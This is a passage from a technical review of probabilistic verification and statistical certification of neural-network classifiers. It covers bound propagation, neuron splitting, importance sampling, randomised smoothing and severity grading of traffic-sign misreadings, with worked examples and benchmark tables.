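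PV needs a distribution for which it can calculate the exact probability of a box, meaning a range for each input. Most standard distributions of a single quantity qualify, as do mixtures of them and Bayesian networks, which describe how several quantities depend on one another. A Bayesian network could express that wet roads and a low sun coincide more often in winter. Inputs with a correlated normal distribution require an extra linear layer in front of the neural network to turn independent values into correlated ones.

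In one test on the five-input ACAS Xu networks for aircraft, PV took an average of 21 seconds on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. Boetius and colleagues prefer guaranteed limits to confidence intervals for high-risk uses because a confidence interval may not contain the true value. PV's guarantee has a small gap because it does not yet account for rounding errors when it adds probabilities.

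### Linear limits and characteristic functions

Some earlier methods avoided splitting. *PROVEN* uses bound propagation to obtain two linear functions of the pixel values, one never above the margin and one never below it. The margin is positive whenever the lower function is positive, so the probability that the lower function is positive is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability that the margin is positive. The upper function gives an upper limit in the same way.

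A linear function of random noise is a weighted sum, as in the example with 3,072 values. If the noise is normally distributed, so is the sum, and a standard formula gives its probabilities. If the noise values are independent and each has a known maximum size, a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's bounds the probability that the sum is far from its average.

This takes almost no computation beyond the worst-case calculation. *PROVEN* reports results for networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, where the margin must stay positive with a probability of 99.99%. (The paper calls this a confidence level, but it is a probability over the noise.) The method could certify noise up to 78.9% stronger than the worst-case method for small networks, and up to 32.8% stronger for large ones. These gains are small compared with the gap in the example, partly because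 the linear functions have to hold over the whole region, so they fit the true margin less well as the region grows.

In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (2022), Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried to calculate the full distribution of a network's output. A characteristic function is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution. Adding independent quantities multiplies their characteristic functions, which makes weighted sums easy to handle, and a known formula gives the effect of the ReLU, max(0, z). The method applies these rules layer by layer and then converts the result back into probabilities. It even works for the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean.

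They tested it on 1,000 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. The average error ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on how finely the program sampled the functions, and the average time per network ranged from 0.03 to 19 seconds. In one case, it estimated the probability of a safe output at 23.6%, whereas brute-force sampling gave 27.9%. Such estimates can be useful, but they have no guaranteed maximum error, so they cannot prove requirement 3.

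A more basic problem is that the method assumes the neurons in each layer are independent, as Wang and Tsiotras (2025) point out in *BaB-prob*. In the two-neuron network used earlier to explain bound propagation, a is max(0, u + v) and b is max(0, u − v), and the network outputs "go straight" only if a + b exceeds 2.5. The sum can never be that large, because both neurons depend on the same u and v. But if u and v are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, treating a and b as independent gives "go straight" a probability of 1.3%. In another network, the same assumption could hide a real failure.

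### Splitting on neurons

Wang and Tsiotras's program, also called BaB-prob, combines the linear functions from *PROVEN* with the neuron splitting used in ordinary branch and bound. The two-neuron network shows how this works. Its margin of "stop" over "no entry" is 1.5 − a. Suppose, for this calculation only, that "no entry" is on the danger list.

Before any split, the straight-line upper limit for a is (u + v + 2)/2. This guarantees a positive margin when u + v is below 1, which has a probability of 87.5%, so the failure probability is at most 12.5%. The simplest lower limit for a is zero, so it is possible that no input fails.

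BaB-prob now splits on the sign of u + v. If the sum is negative, a is zero and the margin is 1.5, so the network doesn't fail. If the sum is positive, a equals u + v, and the network fails when u + v exceeds 1.5, which has a probability of 3.125%. This one split replaces the range of 0 to 12.5% with the exact probability. Halving the ranges of u and v instead would take longer, because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is diagonal and rectangles only approximate it.

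In a larger network, BaB-prob keeps a list of such cases, each with a lower and an upper limit on its probability. It splits the case with the widest gap between these limits, recalculates the linear functions, and adds up the limits over all cases. Once it has split every undecided neuron in a case, no approximation remains and the two limits coincide. Since a network has finitely many neurons, Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

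The order of the splits matters a great deal. One version of BaB-prob works through the layers from first to last. Another estimates how much each split would tighten the limits, and skips neurons whose linear limits leave their sign undecided with a probability above 1%. The first version did better on fully connected image networks. The second did better on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and sometimes needed only a hundredth as many splits.

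Each method had 120 seconds per case to determine whether an image network scores the true class higher than one randomly chosen wrong class with at least 95% probability when every pixel has normally distributed noise. The table shows the share of cases each method settled, using the better version of BaB-prob in each row.

| Network | Uncertain inputs | *PROVEN* | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
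| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safeNLP, text classification | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, ten layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Colour photographs, four convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting inputs, as PV does, works best when there are few inputs, and splitting neurons works better when there are many. BaB-prob took an average of 0.25 seconds on a digit network with two layers of 256 neurons, and 65 seconds on the network in the table. It stops as soon as it has determined whether the probability is above or below 95%, so its results don't include a final width for the limits.

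A 95% threshold is very lenient for a car, because a classifier that misread one stop sign in twenty as "go straight" would pass. The noise in the image tests was also very weak. For the digits, Wang and Tsiotras chose it so that 99.7% of the noisy pictures are within a distance of 0.02 from the original. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and this is ordinary geometric distance, each value typically changes by about a sixth of a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale, which is less than the typical error from rounding to whole numbers.

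The published results are also less certain than the theorem suggests. Splitting on a neuron cuts the set of inputs along a slanted surface, and calculating the exact probability of a region with many slanted sides is slow when there are thousands of input variables. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. Their confidence in the answer was above 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the cases they settled. PV doesn't need sampling because it uses boxes, whose probabilities are easy to calculate.

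### Cutting near the boundary

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, went back to dividing the inputs into boxes but chose the cuts more carefully. Halving takes no account of where the failures begin. A program that started with the full range of glare would make its first cuts at 5, 7.5 and 8.75, all well below 9.8. Theirs runs the network on random inputs first, to see roughly where the output changes from safe to unsafe. It repeats four steps:

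1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random points in this box. If some are safe and some unsafe, keep mainly the points whose outputs are close to the boundary.
3. Fit a regression tree to these points. This is a series of cuts, each on a single input, that separates points with different outputs and so divides the box into smaller ones.
4. Use bound propagation to prove each smaller box safe or unsafe, or leave it undecided.

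In the glare example, a tree might cut at 9.78 and 9.82. The failure probability would then be between 1.8% and 2.2%, which is close to what five halvings achieved. The random points only affect where the tree cuts. A badly placed cut wastes time but cannot make the limits wrong, because a box counts as safe or unsafe only after this has been proved.

Li and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, for which the probability of a box is a simple product. They tested nine ACAS Xu networks for the probability of wrongly advising "clear of conflict". They compared their program with ProbStar, an earlier tool that follows sets of inputs through the network and adds up their probabilities. Three of the nine results are below, with both tools running in parallel.

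| Network | Failure probability, regression trees | Time | Failure probability, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 1.5% | 47 s | 0.3% to 6.6% | 316 s |
| 3-1 | 2.8% to 7.7% | 190 s | 3.1% to 8.6% | 274 s |
| 3-7 | 0.01% to 7.6% | 386 s | 0.2% to 8.8% | 465 s |

The new method gave narrower ranges for all nine networks, from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide. But ProbStar's lower limit was higher for eight of them, so it was better at proving that failures exist. If both sets of limits are valid, an engineer can run both tools and keep the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits, which gives a range of 0.3% to 1.5% for network 1-6.

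The gaps remain because the program stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 0.001%. These small probabilities add up, and for network 3-7 at least 7,600 undecided boxes must have been left. A longer run would narrow the gaps.

Li and colleagues also tried simple branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box. It timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This shows the value of well-placed cuts, but it is weak evidence against PV, because PV has a better rule for choosing which side to cut and settled 92% of the ACAS Xu cases within two minutes in Wang and Tsiotras's easier test.

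A second experiment used rocket-landing networks with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The program finished in 13 to 34 seconds, but the gaps were between 8 and 65 percentage points. A gap of 65 points gives almost no information. The gaps were this wide partly because the program stopped earlier here, at boxes with a probability of 0.1%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in computation with the number of inputs is still a problem for their method.

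### Why a few physical quantities work better than thousands of pixels

A box stays undecided when the boundary between safe and dangerous inputs passes through it. Suppose a program cuts the range of every input into 100 parts, and the boundary crosses the whole region like a wall. With one input, a single part contains the boundary. With two inputs, about 100 boxes do, with five about 100 million, and with nine about 10^16. The undecided boxes make up about 1% of the region in each case, so reaching the same precision takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows.

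Larger boxes away from the boundary and well-placed cuts reduce these numbers but do not stop the growth. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is #P-hard even when all inputs are equally likely, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient general method for doing that. Boetius and colleagues add that the hardness result does not determine which cases can be solved in practice.

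A few numbers are often enough to describe a sensor imperfection, such as one for glare or two for brightness and contrast. If the formula for the imperfection is placed in front of the network, as in the proofs for lighting, the program only has to divide the ranges of these numbers into boxes. The network can still be hard to bound, but the number of boxes no longer depends on the number of pixels.

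The distribution is also easier to justify, because a test car can record how strong the glare is at each sign it passes. Nobody can measure how 3,072 pixel values vary jointly, and treating them as independent leads to errors like the one with the cloud.

None of these studies tested this combination of a physical formula, an image classifier and a probability, and none took its distribution from a real sensor. The image tests added artificial noise to benchmark images, while the ACAS Xu and rocket networks take quantities such as positions and speeds as inputs. Boetius and colleagues came closest to using real data, building some of their distributions from income records to test whether a network treats groups fairly.

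The ACAS Xu test comes closest to using a danger list, because it forbids one specific piece of advice and ignores all other errors. For image classifiers, *PROVEN* and Wang and Tsiotras bound the margin over one other class at a time. Adding up the failure probabilities for every class on a danger list would give a valid upper limit, but it could be far too high, for the same reason that the earlier shortcut gave 14.7% instead of 2% in the glare example. PV can handle the exact condition because it accepts formulas that contain maxima. The user would ask for the probability that the highest score on the danger list is at least as high as the highest score off it.

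### When the assumed distribution changes

A proof that a piece of the glare range is safe holds for any distribution of glare. After the first three halvings, glare from 0 to 9.75 is safe, glare from 9.875 to 10 is dangerous, and the part in between is undecided. To try another distribution, we only have to recalculate the probabilities of these three pieces.

| Assumption about glare | Calculated limits | True value |
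|---|---|---|
| All levels equally likely | 1.25% to 2.5% | 2% |
| Frequency falls steadily to zero at level 10 | 0.016% to 0.063% | 0.04% |
| Frequency rises steadily from zero at level 0 | 2.5% to 4.9% | 4.0% |
| One sign in ten has glare of exactly 10, otherwise all levels equally likely | 11.1% to 12.3% | 11.8% |

The highest true value is almost 300 times the lowest, although every row uses the same classifier and proofs. A requirement of at most 1% would hold in only the second of the four rows.

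*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that does not rely on a specific input distribution. It runs random inputs through the network to find narrower ranges for the neurons' values, then calculates linear bounds from these ranges. A statistical theorem guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that at most a chosen share of inputs produce values outside the ranges. However, this guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. For example, if the chosen share is 2% and the samples are spread evenly over all glare levels, the ranges may leave out 2% of those levels, which could include the glare a driver meets every evening.

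A more complete reply to the objection is to calculate the limit for a whole family of distributions and report the highest value in it. Boetius and colleagues, Wang and Tsiotras, and Li and colleagues each work with one stated distribution at a time, but in the glare example the extra step is easy. The answer depends on what we are willing to assume:

- If no range of glare levels is more than twice as likely as it would be with all levels equally likely, the failure probability is at most 2 × 2.5% = 5%.
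- If the glare follows some unknown mixture of the first three patterns in the table, the failure probability is at most 4.9%, because a mixture cannot fail more often than its worst component.
- If we know only that the average glare is at most 3, the limit rises to 31%, because the glare could be zero at most signs and extreme at the rest.

If the family includes every possible distribution, the requirement becomes as strict as requirement 2. The choice of family therefore determines how well the limit protects against unfavorable road conditions or a deliberate attack, and that choice needs supporting evidence.

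The halving makes that evidence easier to collect. Every upper limit in the table is the probability that the glare exceeds 9.75, so an engineer needs only a reliable upper limit on how often glare gets that strong, not the whole distribution. Test cars would have to measure how often this happens on the worst roads and at the worst times of year, because an average over all roads could hide a junction where the glare is that strong every evening.

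## Statistical guarantees from sampled images

Unlike proofs and calculated bounds, sampling does not require the network's weights or a formula for the imperfection. Proofs and calculated bounds also become slow or loose as networks grow. To sample, an engineer makes randomly altered copies of an image, runs the classifier on each and counts how many it assigns to the dangerous class. The copies can come from a formula, a simulator or photographs of a printed sign under a lamp, as long as they follow the stated distribution. The engineer then uses the count to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. This limit may be wrong, but the engineer can choose how rarely that happens.

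### Counting failures

Let p be the failure probability. One random copy is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent copies are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. This is below 5% whenever p is larger than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An engineer who claims, after n clean trials, that p is at most this limit will therefore be wrong in fewer than 5% of repetitions of the test, which is what 95% confidence means. For large n, the limit is very close to 3/n.

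| Limit on the failure probability | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 69,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 69 million |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes little more than twice as many trials, but making the limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

The classifier in the glare example has a failure probability of 2%. If someone tries 100 random glare levels, there is a 13% chance that none of them causes a failure. The formula then gives a limit of 3%, and the true probability is still within it. It would be wrong to conclude from 100 clean trials that the classifier never fails.

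If some trials fail, the limit given by the Clopper-Pearson method is the largest p at which that many failures or fewer would occur at least 5% of the time. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

The calculation works for any definition of failure, so counting only readings on the danger list as failures takes no extra effort. However, no finite number of trials without a failure can show that the failure probability is zero. *PRoA* (2022), which verifies black-box classifiers against transformations of the whole image, treats a tolerance of zero as equivalent to the worst-case requirement.

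*CC-Cert* measures how far the classifier's outputs move in each trial, not just whether the class changes, to set much smaller limits on the failure probability than counting failures allows. For brightness changes of up to 40%, it reports failure probabilities below 1 in 10 million for almost 60% of a set of small photographs. A limit this small requires an assumption about changes too rare to appear in the sample, because a classifier could make no errors on a million copies and still have a failure probability of 1 in a million.

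The simple formula requires independent trials, so 90 consecutive video frames of one sign do not count as 90 trials. The engineer must also fix the number of trials beforehand, and can't repair the classifier after a failure and then reuse the same copies. Testing many images increases the chance that some limits are false. With 1,000 separate limits at 95% confidence, an average of up to 50 may be false.

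### Steering the samples

Measuring a small probability takes more samples than bounding it. The number of failures in a random sample typically varies by about its square root, so an estimate with a typical error of 10% needs about 100 failures. If the failure probability is 10^−r, getting that many failures takes about 10^(r+2) samples, the figure given in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). Measuring a failure probability of 1 in a million would take about 100 million samples.

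Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing more samples where failures are likely and giving each of them less weight. As *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) explains, a sample's weight is its probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the distribution it was drawn from.

In the glare example, we could draw half the samples from the full range of 0 to 10 and half from 9 to 10. Levels above 9 then appear 5.5 times as often as they should, so each sample above 9 gets a weight of 1/5.5, or 0.18. In 1,000 samples we expect about 110 dangerous readings instead of 20. Their weights add to 20, which gives the correct estimate of 2%. The typical error falls from 22% of that value to 9%.

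*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation as breaking a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. The program might first find the tenth of all samples with the smallest margins, generate new samples with margins in that range, take the worst tenth of those, and so on. After six rounds it reaches an event with a probability of 1 in a million, possibly with a few thousand runs. The method requires the classifier's scores, not just the reported class.

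In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues applied importance sampling to MicronNet, a compact network that classifies 98.7% of GTSRB images correctly. They took one correctly classified 32-by-32-pixel image from each class and added normally distributed noise to every pixel, at two strengths. They counted any misclassification as a failure, whether or not it was dangerous.

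With 1,024 pixel values, nobody can guess where the failures lie, so Arief and colleagues trained a second, small network to predict which noisy images MicronNet would misread. They used an optimisation program to search this network for the most probable ways to fail, then drew the final samples from around those points. The table compares this method, Deep IS, with plain sampling and with Deep-PrAE, an earlier method that gives only an upper limit. The sample counts are those reported for a relative error of 10%.

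| Method | Result, stronger noise | Samples | Result, weaker noise | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 8.6 in 10,000 | 90,239 | 2.0 in a million | 18,181,798 |
| Deep IS | about 9% lower | 44,204 | 2.04 in a million | 418,983 |
| Deep-PrAE (upper limit) | 86 in 10,000 | 21,203 | 29 in a million | 118,370 |

For the weaker noise, Deep IS needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. At 2 failures in a million, 18 million plain samples contain about 36 failures, so the usual formula gives the plain-sampling estimate a typical error of 17%, not 10%. That estimate is therefore too uncertain to show that Deep IS was within 2% of the truth. The 9% shortfall for the stronger noise could also be chance.

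Steering needs fewer samples, but the preparation also takes time. Finding the first 100 failure points took 72 hours, while a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would finish all 18 million plain samples in about five hours. Steering saves time when each run is slow, as in a detailed simulation of a drive, or when failures are even rarer.

### Failures that steering misses

Arief and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, engineers can seriously underestimate the risk and have difficulty detecting the error. To see how, suppose a reflection in the glare example also causes dangerous readings between levels 4 and 4.1, so the true failure probability is 3%. An engineer who doesn't know this draws 99% of the samples from levels 9 to 10 and 1% from the full range.

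A thousand samples then have about a 10% chance of including any from the new dangerous interval. In about nine runs out of ten, the estimate will be close to 2% and will look precise because there are many failures above 9.8. In the remaining run, a single sample with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 12%. The method is correct on average, but a single run usually gives an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error.

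*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates the problem on an artificial task with three separate failure regions. An existing adaptive sampling method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper proposes a sampling distribution with heavier tails, which tries unlikely places more often. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) always mixes in samples from the original distribution. This keeps every weight below a fixed maximum, making it possible to state a limit at a chosen confidence level.

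The same risk applies to Deep IS. It used only the first 100 of a far larger number of failure points, and its inventors say its correctness guarantee is much weaker than Deep-PrAE's. For a safety case, the upper limit may be the better choice even when it is 14 times too high.

A worst-case proof is a safer way to choose where to sample, because it rules out failures in the range left unsampled. If a verifier has shown that all glare levels from 0 to 9 are harmless, the engineer only has to sample from 9 to 10. About 3,000 trials without a failure limit the failure probability within that interval to 1 in 1,000. The interval contains a tenth of all glare levels, so the limit for the full range is 1 in 10,000. Reaching the same limit by sampling the full range would take about ten times as many trials.

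### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee about every image in a region, including those an attacker would choose. To get it, the engineer has to replace the classifier with a vote among many runs of it. This method, randomised smoothing, works as follows for one image:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
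2. Run the original classifier on each copy and count the answers.
3. Report the most frequent class.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower confidence limit p_A for the probability of the winning class and an upper limit p_B for that of the runner-up.
5. Calculate the radius within which the answer can't change.

*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) gives the formula for this radius, which goes back to work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019:

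R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. If glare or an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud moves with it. When r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the votes can't change much. For any original classifier, the winner's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), and these two bounds are equal when r = R.

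Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the limits are 99% for "stop" and 1% for the runner-up. Then R is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58. R is the Euclidean distance over all 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32-pixel image, so it would allow one value to change by 148 grey levels out of 255, or all of them by 2.7 each.

More copies give a larger radius, but with sharply diminishing returns. If the classifier reads all 10,000 copies as "stop" and the accepted risk of error is 0.1%, the lower limit p_A is 99.93% and R is about 3.2σ. Reaching 4σ would take almost 220,000 copies, all read as "stop". A larger σ also increases the radius, but only while the classifier can still read the noisier copies.

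The 0.1% is the maximum chance, over repeated sampling, that the limits p_A and p_B are wrong and the radius may therefore be too large, not the probability that the classifier fails. If the limits are right, no image within the radius changes the answer, including rare or deliberately crafted ones. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this risk level, with 10,000 copies per image, and seeks tighter limits from the same votes.

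### The guarantee belongs to the vote

*Position* (2025) points out that smoothing turns the model into a different classifier, and that the certificate applies only to the smoothed one. The original network could read the unaltered image of the stop sign as "go straight" even if it reads 99% of the noisy copies of the image as "stop". The certificate therefore guarantees nothing for a car that runs the original network once per frame.

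Even a car that votes only approximates the certified classifier, whose answer is the most probable class over infinitely many copies of the image. The car counts a finite number of copies, so it can pick a different class when the vote is close. In a close vote, the program has to draw more copies or withhold an answer, and the car needs a safe response when it gets no answer.

Voting also takes time. At 30 frames a second, 100 copies per frame means 3,000 network runs a second for one sign. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls slow prediction and certification the method's main weakness. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network, and reports nearly ten times faster certification on two collections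 of photographs.

Accuracy also drops, because ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly. The usual remedy is to train the network on noisy images. Another is to remove the noise with a separate network before classifying the copy, the approach studied in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

### Blur and brightness

Like other pixel limits, a radius of 0.58 covers very little of what light and weather do to an image. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, therefore randomised the imperfection itself. Their classifier votes over copies of the image with random brightness to protect against changes in brightness, or with random blur to protect against blur.

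This works well when two changes of the same kind combine into one. Suppose glare has brightened an image by 40 grey levels, and the classifier then makes copies with random brightness shifts centred on zero. It would have made the same copies from the clean image with random shifts centred on 40. The cloud of copies has moved by 40, as in the pixel case, but along a single dimension. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 30 grey levels and the limits are again 99% and 1%, the radius is 30 × 2.33 = 70 grey levels. Raising every value of a 32-by-32-pixel image by 70 moves the image a geometric distance of about 15, which is 26 times the radius from pixel noise.

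Gaussian blurs also add, in that blurring an image twice is the same as blurring it once with the sum of the two squared widths. Combined changes of brightness and contrast do not simply add, because changing the contrast rescales any brightness added before it. Two such changes in a row still amount to a single change of brightness and contrast, so Li and colleagues call the family resolvable and derive a more complicated condition for it. Blur, shifts, brightness and contrast applied together also form a resolvable family.

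The brightness formula has no upper limit, whereas a sensor's pixel values stop at 255. If glare has pushed half a sign to 255, darkening a copy of the image does not bring back the digits, so the glare and the darkening no longer combine into a single brightness change. The guarantee therefore suits moderate exposure changes better than severe glare.

### Rotation and camera movement

On a grid of pixels, rotating an image twice by 15 degrees doesn't give the same result as rotating it once by 30 degrees. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) describes in detail how each rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so two rotations give a slightly softer picture than one. The random copies of a rotated image therefore could not have come from the clean image, and the argument from the shifted cloud no longer holds.

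Li and colleagues use pixel noise to certify a whole range of rotations. They rotate the image to a series of closely spaced angles and calculate the pixel-noise radius R at each. They then calculate the greatest distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest one in the series. For example, if that distance is at most 0.4 and every R is at least 0.58, every rotated image in the range lies within a certified radius, including those at angles they did not test.

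The distance calculation combines finely spaced comparisons with a limit on how fast the picture can change with the angle, much as the proofs over camera angle do. It is fast because it doesn't involve the classifier. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles with 200 comparison points between neighbouring angles, and the calculation took less than two seconds per image. The voting takes much more computation. With 10,000 copies at each of 556 angles, one decision could need more than five million runs of the classifier, though their program stops early at an angle once the answer is clear.

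Many other changes have no simple rule for combining. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to imitate them, for example by turning a sharp picture into one with a given amount of defocus. The network adds a number representing the amount of blur to the encoded image, so a change of blur again acts as a shift, and the method adds random noise at that point. It then reduces the radius to allow for errors in the imitation. This correction requires a limit on those errors, and measuring them on test pictures does not guarantee a limit for new ones.

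Camera movement is even harder to handle. If the camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view, so the program can't make the random copies from a single photograph. It needs a model of the scene, as in the MetaRoom benchmark. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 that certifies smoothed classifiers against camera motion. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses a program to generate new viewpoints of radar images, and the classifier votes over those. With the same number of votes, this method withstood attacks better than pixel noise and also improved accuracy on unaltered images, but its accuracy under the attacks tested doesn't guarantee that it will withstand others.

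### How many decisions smoothing certifies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose label the method guarantees over the whole range of changes. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Change | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Shift, up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | 82.2% |
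| Rotation, up to 10° | 70.6% | 65.6% |
| Gaussian blur, width up to 4 pixels | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 58.8% | 54.3% |
| Zoom blur | not covered | 44.6% |
| Defocus blur | not covered | 25.0% |

These ranges are far wider than those in the exhaustive proofs. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, TSS certified 63.6% of the images, while DeepG, a method based on bound propagation, proved 10.6%. Each method used a network trained for it, so the figures reflect differences in training as well as in the calculations. The shift of 20 pixels is somewhat artificial because the program fills the gap at the edge by mirroring the adjacent part of the picture.

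On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, Li and colleagues certified 70.0% of photographs for brightness changes of up to 40% and 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. An ordinary, unsmoothed network classified 74.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only about 20% withstood random brightness changes in the same range, so smoothing helps a great deal with brightness. For rotation, smoothing provided a guarantee but slightly reduced accuracy under random rotations, from 40.0% to 37.8%.

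*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) reports certifying 69% for brightness changes and 62% for brightness and contrast changes together on ImageNet, close to the TSS figures. The method handles more combinations, but it performs poorly when several changes each cover a wide range. With contrast changes of up to 20% and shifts of up to 25 pixels, it certified 9%, because the random copies varied so much that the correct class often received less than half the votes.

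Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the set-up. Korzh and colleagues list GSmooth at zero for blur on CIFAR-10, where Hao and colleagues report 67.4%, and the ranges of blur or the random distributions may have differed. None of the three studies used traffic signs, and all of them forbid every class change. (Smoothing can also be restricted to dangerous classes.)

Korzh and colleagues needed about 1,350 seconds to certify 500 photographs against changes in brightness and contrast, using 1,000 copies of each. That is 2.7 seconds per photograph, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 45 metres. This is fast enough to certify test images in the laboratory, but those certificates don't apply to the new images a car records on the road.

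### When the network is random

Cardelli and colleagues also count outcomes, but they sample networks instead of images because the probability they estimate is over the uncertain weights of a Bayesian neural network.

Each trial takes much more computation than classifying one picture, because the program draws a set of weights and then searches or verifies the whole perturbation set for that network. To save trials, the program recalculates after each one how many more it needs. About 170 to 180 draws are enough, instead of the full 292, when the results indicate that the probability is below 10% or above 90%. On handwritten digits, the procedure averaged 120 seconds per image.

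Cardelli and colleagues tested two GTSRB classes using a network with about 4.3 million weights and roughly 92% accuracy. They compared three ways of approximating the distribution over weights. The most faithful, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, produced the networks that best withstood attacks, but in some cases they were less accurate than the others. On the digits, dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, behaved almost like a single fixed network. Its robustness dropped abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the permitted change grew.

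A manufacturer could use these results to choose a training method, but not to estimate the rate of misreadings on the road, because the images come from attacks and the calculation doesn't include a distribution of glare or dirt.

### What sampling buys and what it costs

The number of clean trials needed for a given limit does not depend on the number of pixels or weights. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials whether the network has two neurons or a billion weights, although the larger network takes longer to run. Proofs and calculated bounds do not have this advantage. Sampling also works on the complete program in the car, including its rounding errors and any image processing before the network.

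At 1,000 runs a second, 30,000 runs take 30 seconds for a single test image and would take a little over four days for all 12,630 test images of GTSRB. Establishing a limit of 1 in 10 million would take more than eight hours for each image and about 12 years for the whole set at the same speed.

The dependence on the sampling distribution is harder to remove with more computing time. If 30,000 evenly spread glare levels are all harmless, the dangerous levels probably make up less than a ten-thousandth of the range. But on a road where the evening sun always produces the same glare, every reading could fall within that dangerous part.

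## Guarantees restricted to dangerous misreadings

Most of the image proofs and certificates described so far rule out every class change, including harmless ones. A guarantee against only dangerous changes is easier to obtain, but someone first has to decide which changes are dangerous.

### Grading each misreading

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure that car makers use to list what can go wrong with a part and how serious the consequences would be. The researchers gave every possible confusion between two signs a severity level. Level 0 means no safety risk, level 1 means minor effects that are unlikely to cause an accident, and level 2 means a possible serious accident. These are some of their grades for GTSRB signs:

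| True sign | Read as 60 limit | Read as 120 limit | Read as stop | Read as "danger" | Read as "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 limit | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may drive straight through the junction, so level 2 is an obvious choice. A speed limit read as a stop sign also gets level 2, presumably because the car could brake hard in moving traffic. Level 0 for a stop sign read as "go right" is harder to defend, since the car might turn into the junction without stopping. For a second collection of signs, ArTS, the same researchers gave level 1 to a very similar mistake, a stop sign read as "front or right".

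They used the grades to combine three networks. They first measured how dangerous each network's errors were on half of the GTSRB test images (6,315). An error at level 2 counted 10 points, one at level 1 counted 1, and one at level 0 counted 0. Networks with fewer points got more weight: 57% for EfficientNetB0, 30% for VGG16 and 13% for AlexNet. The system uses weighted soft voting, which multiplies each network's rescaled scores by its weight, adds them up and reports the class with the highest total. The researchers then tested the system on the other half of the images.

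| System | Accuracy | Errors at level 2 | Errors at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.2% | 45 | 155 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.1% | 17 | 27 |
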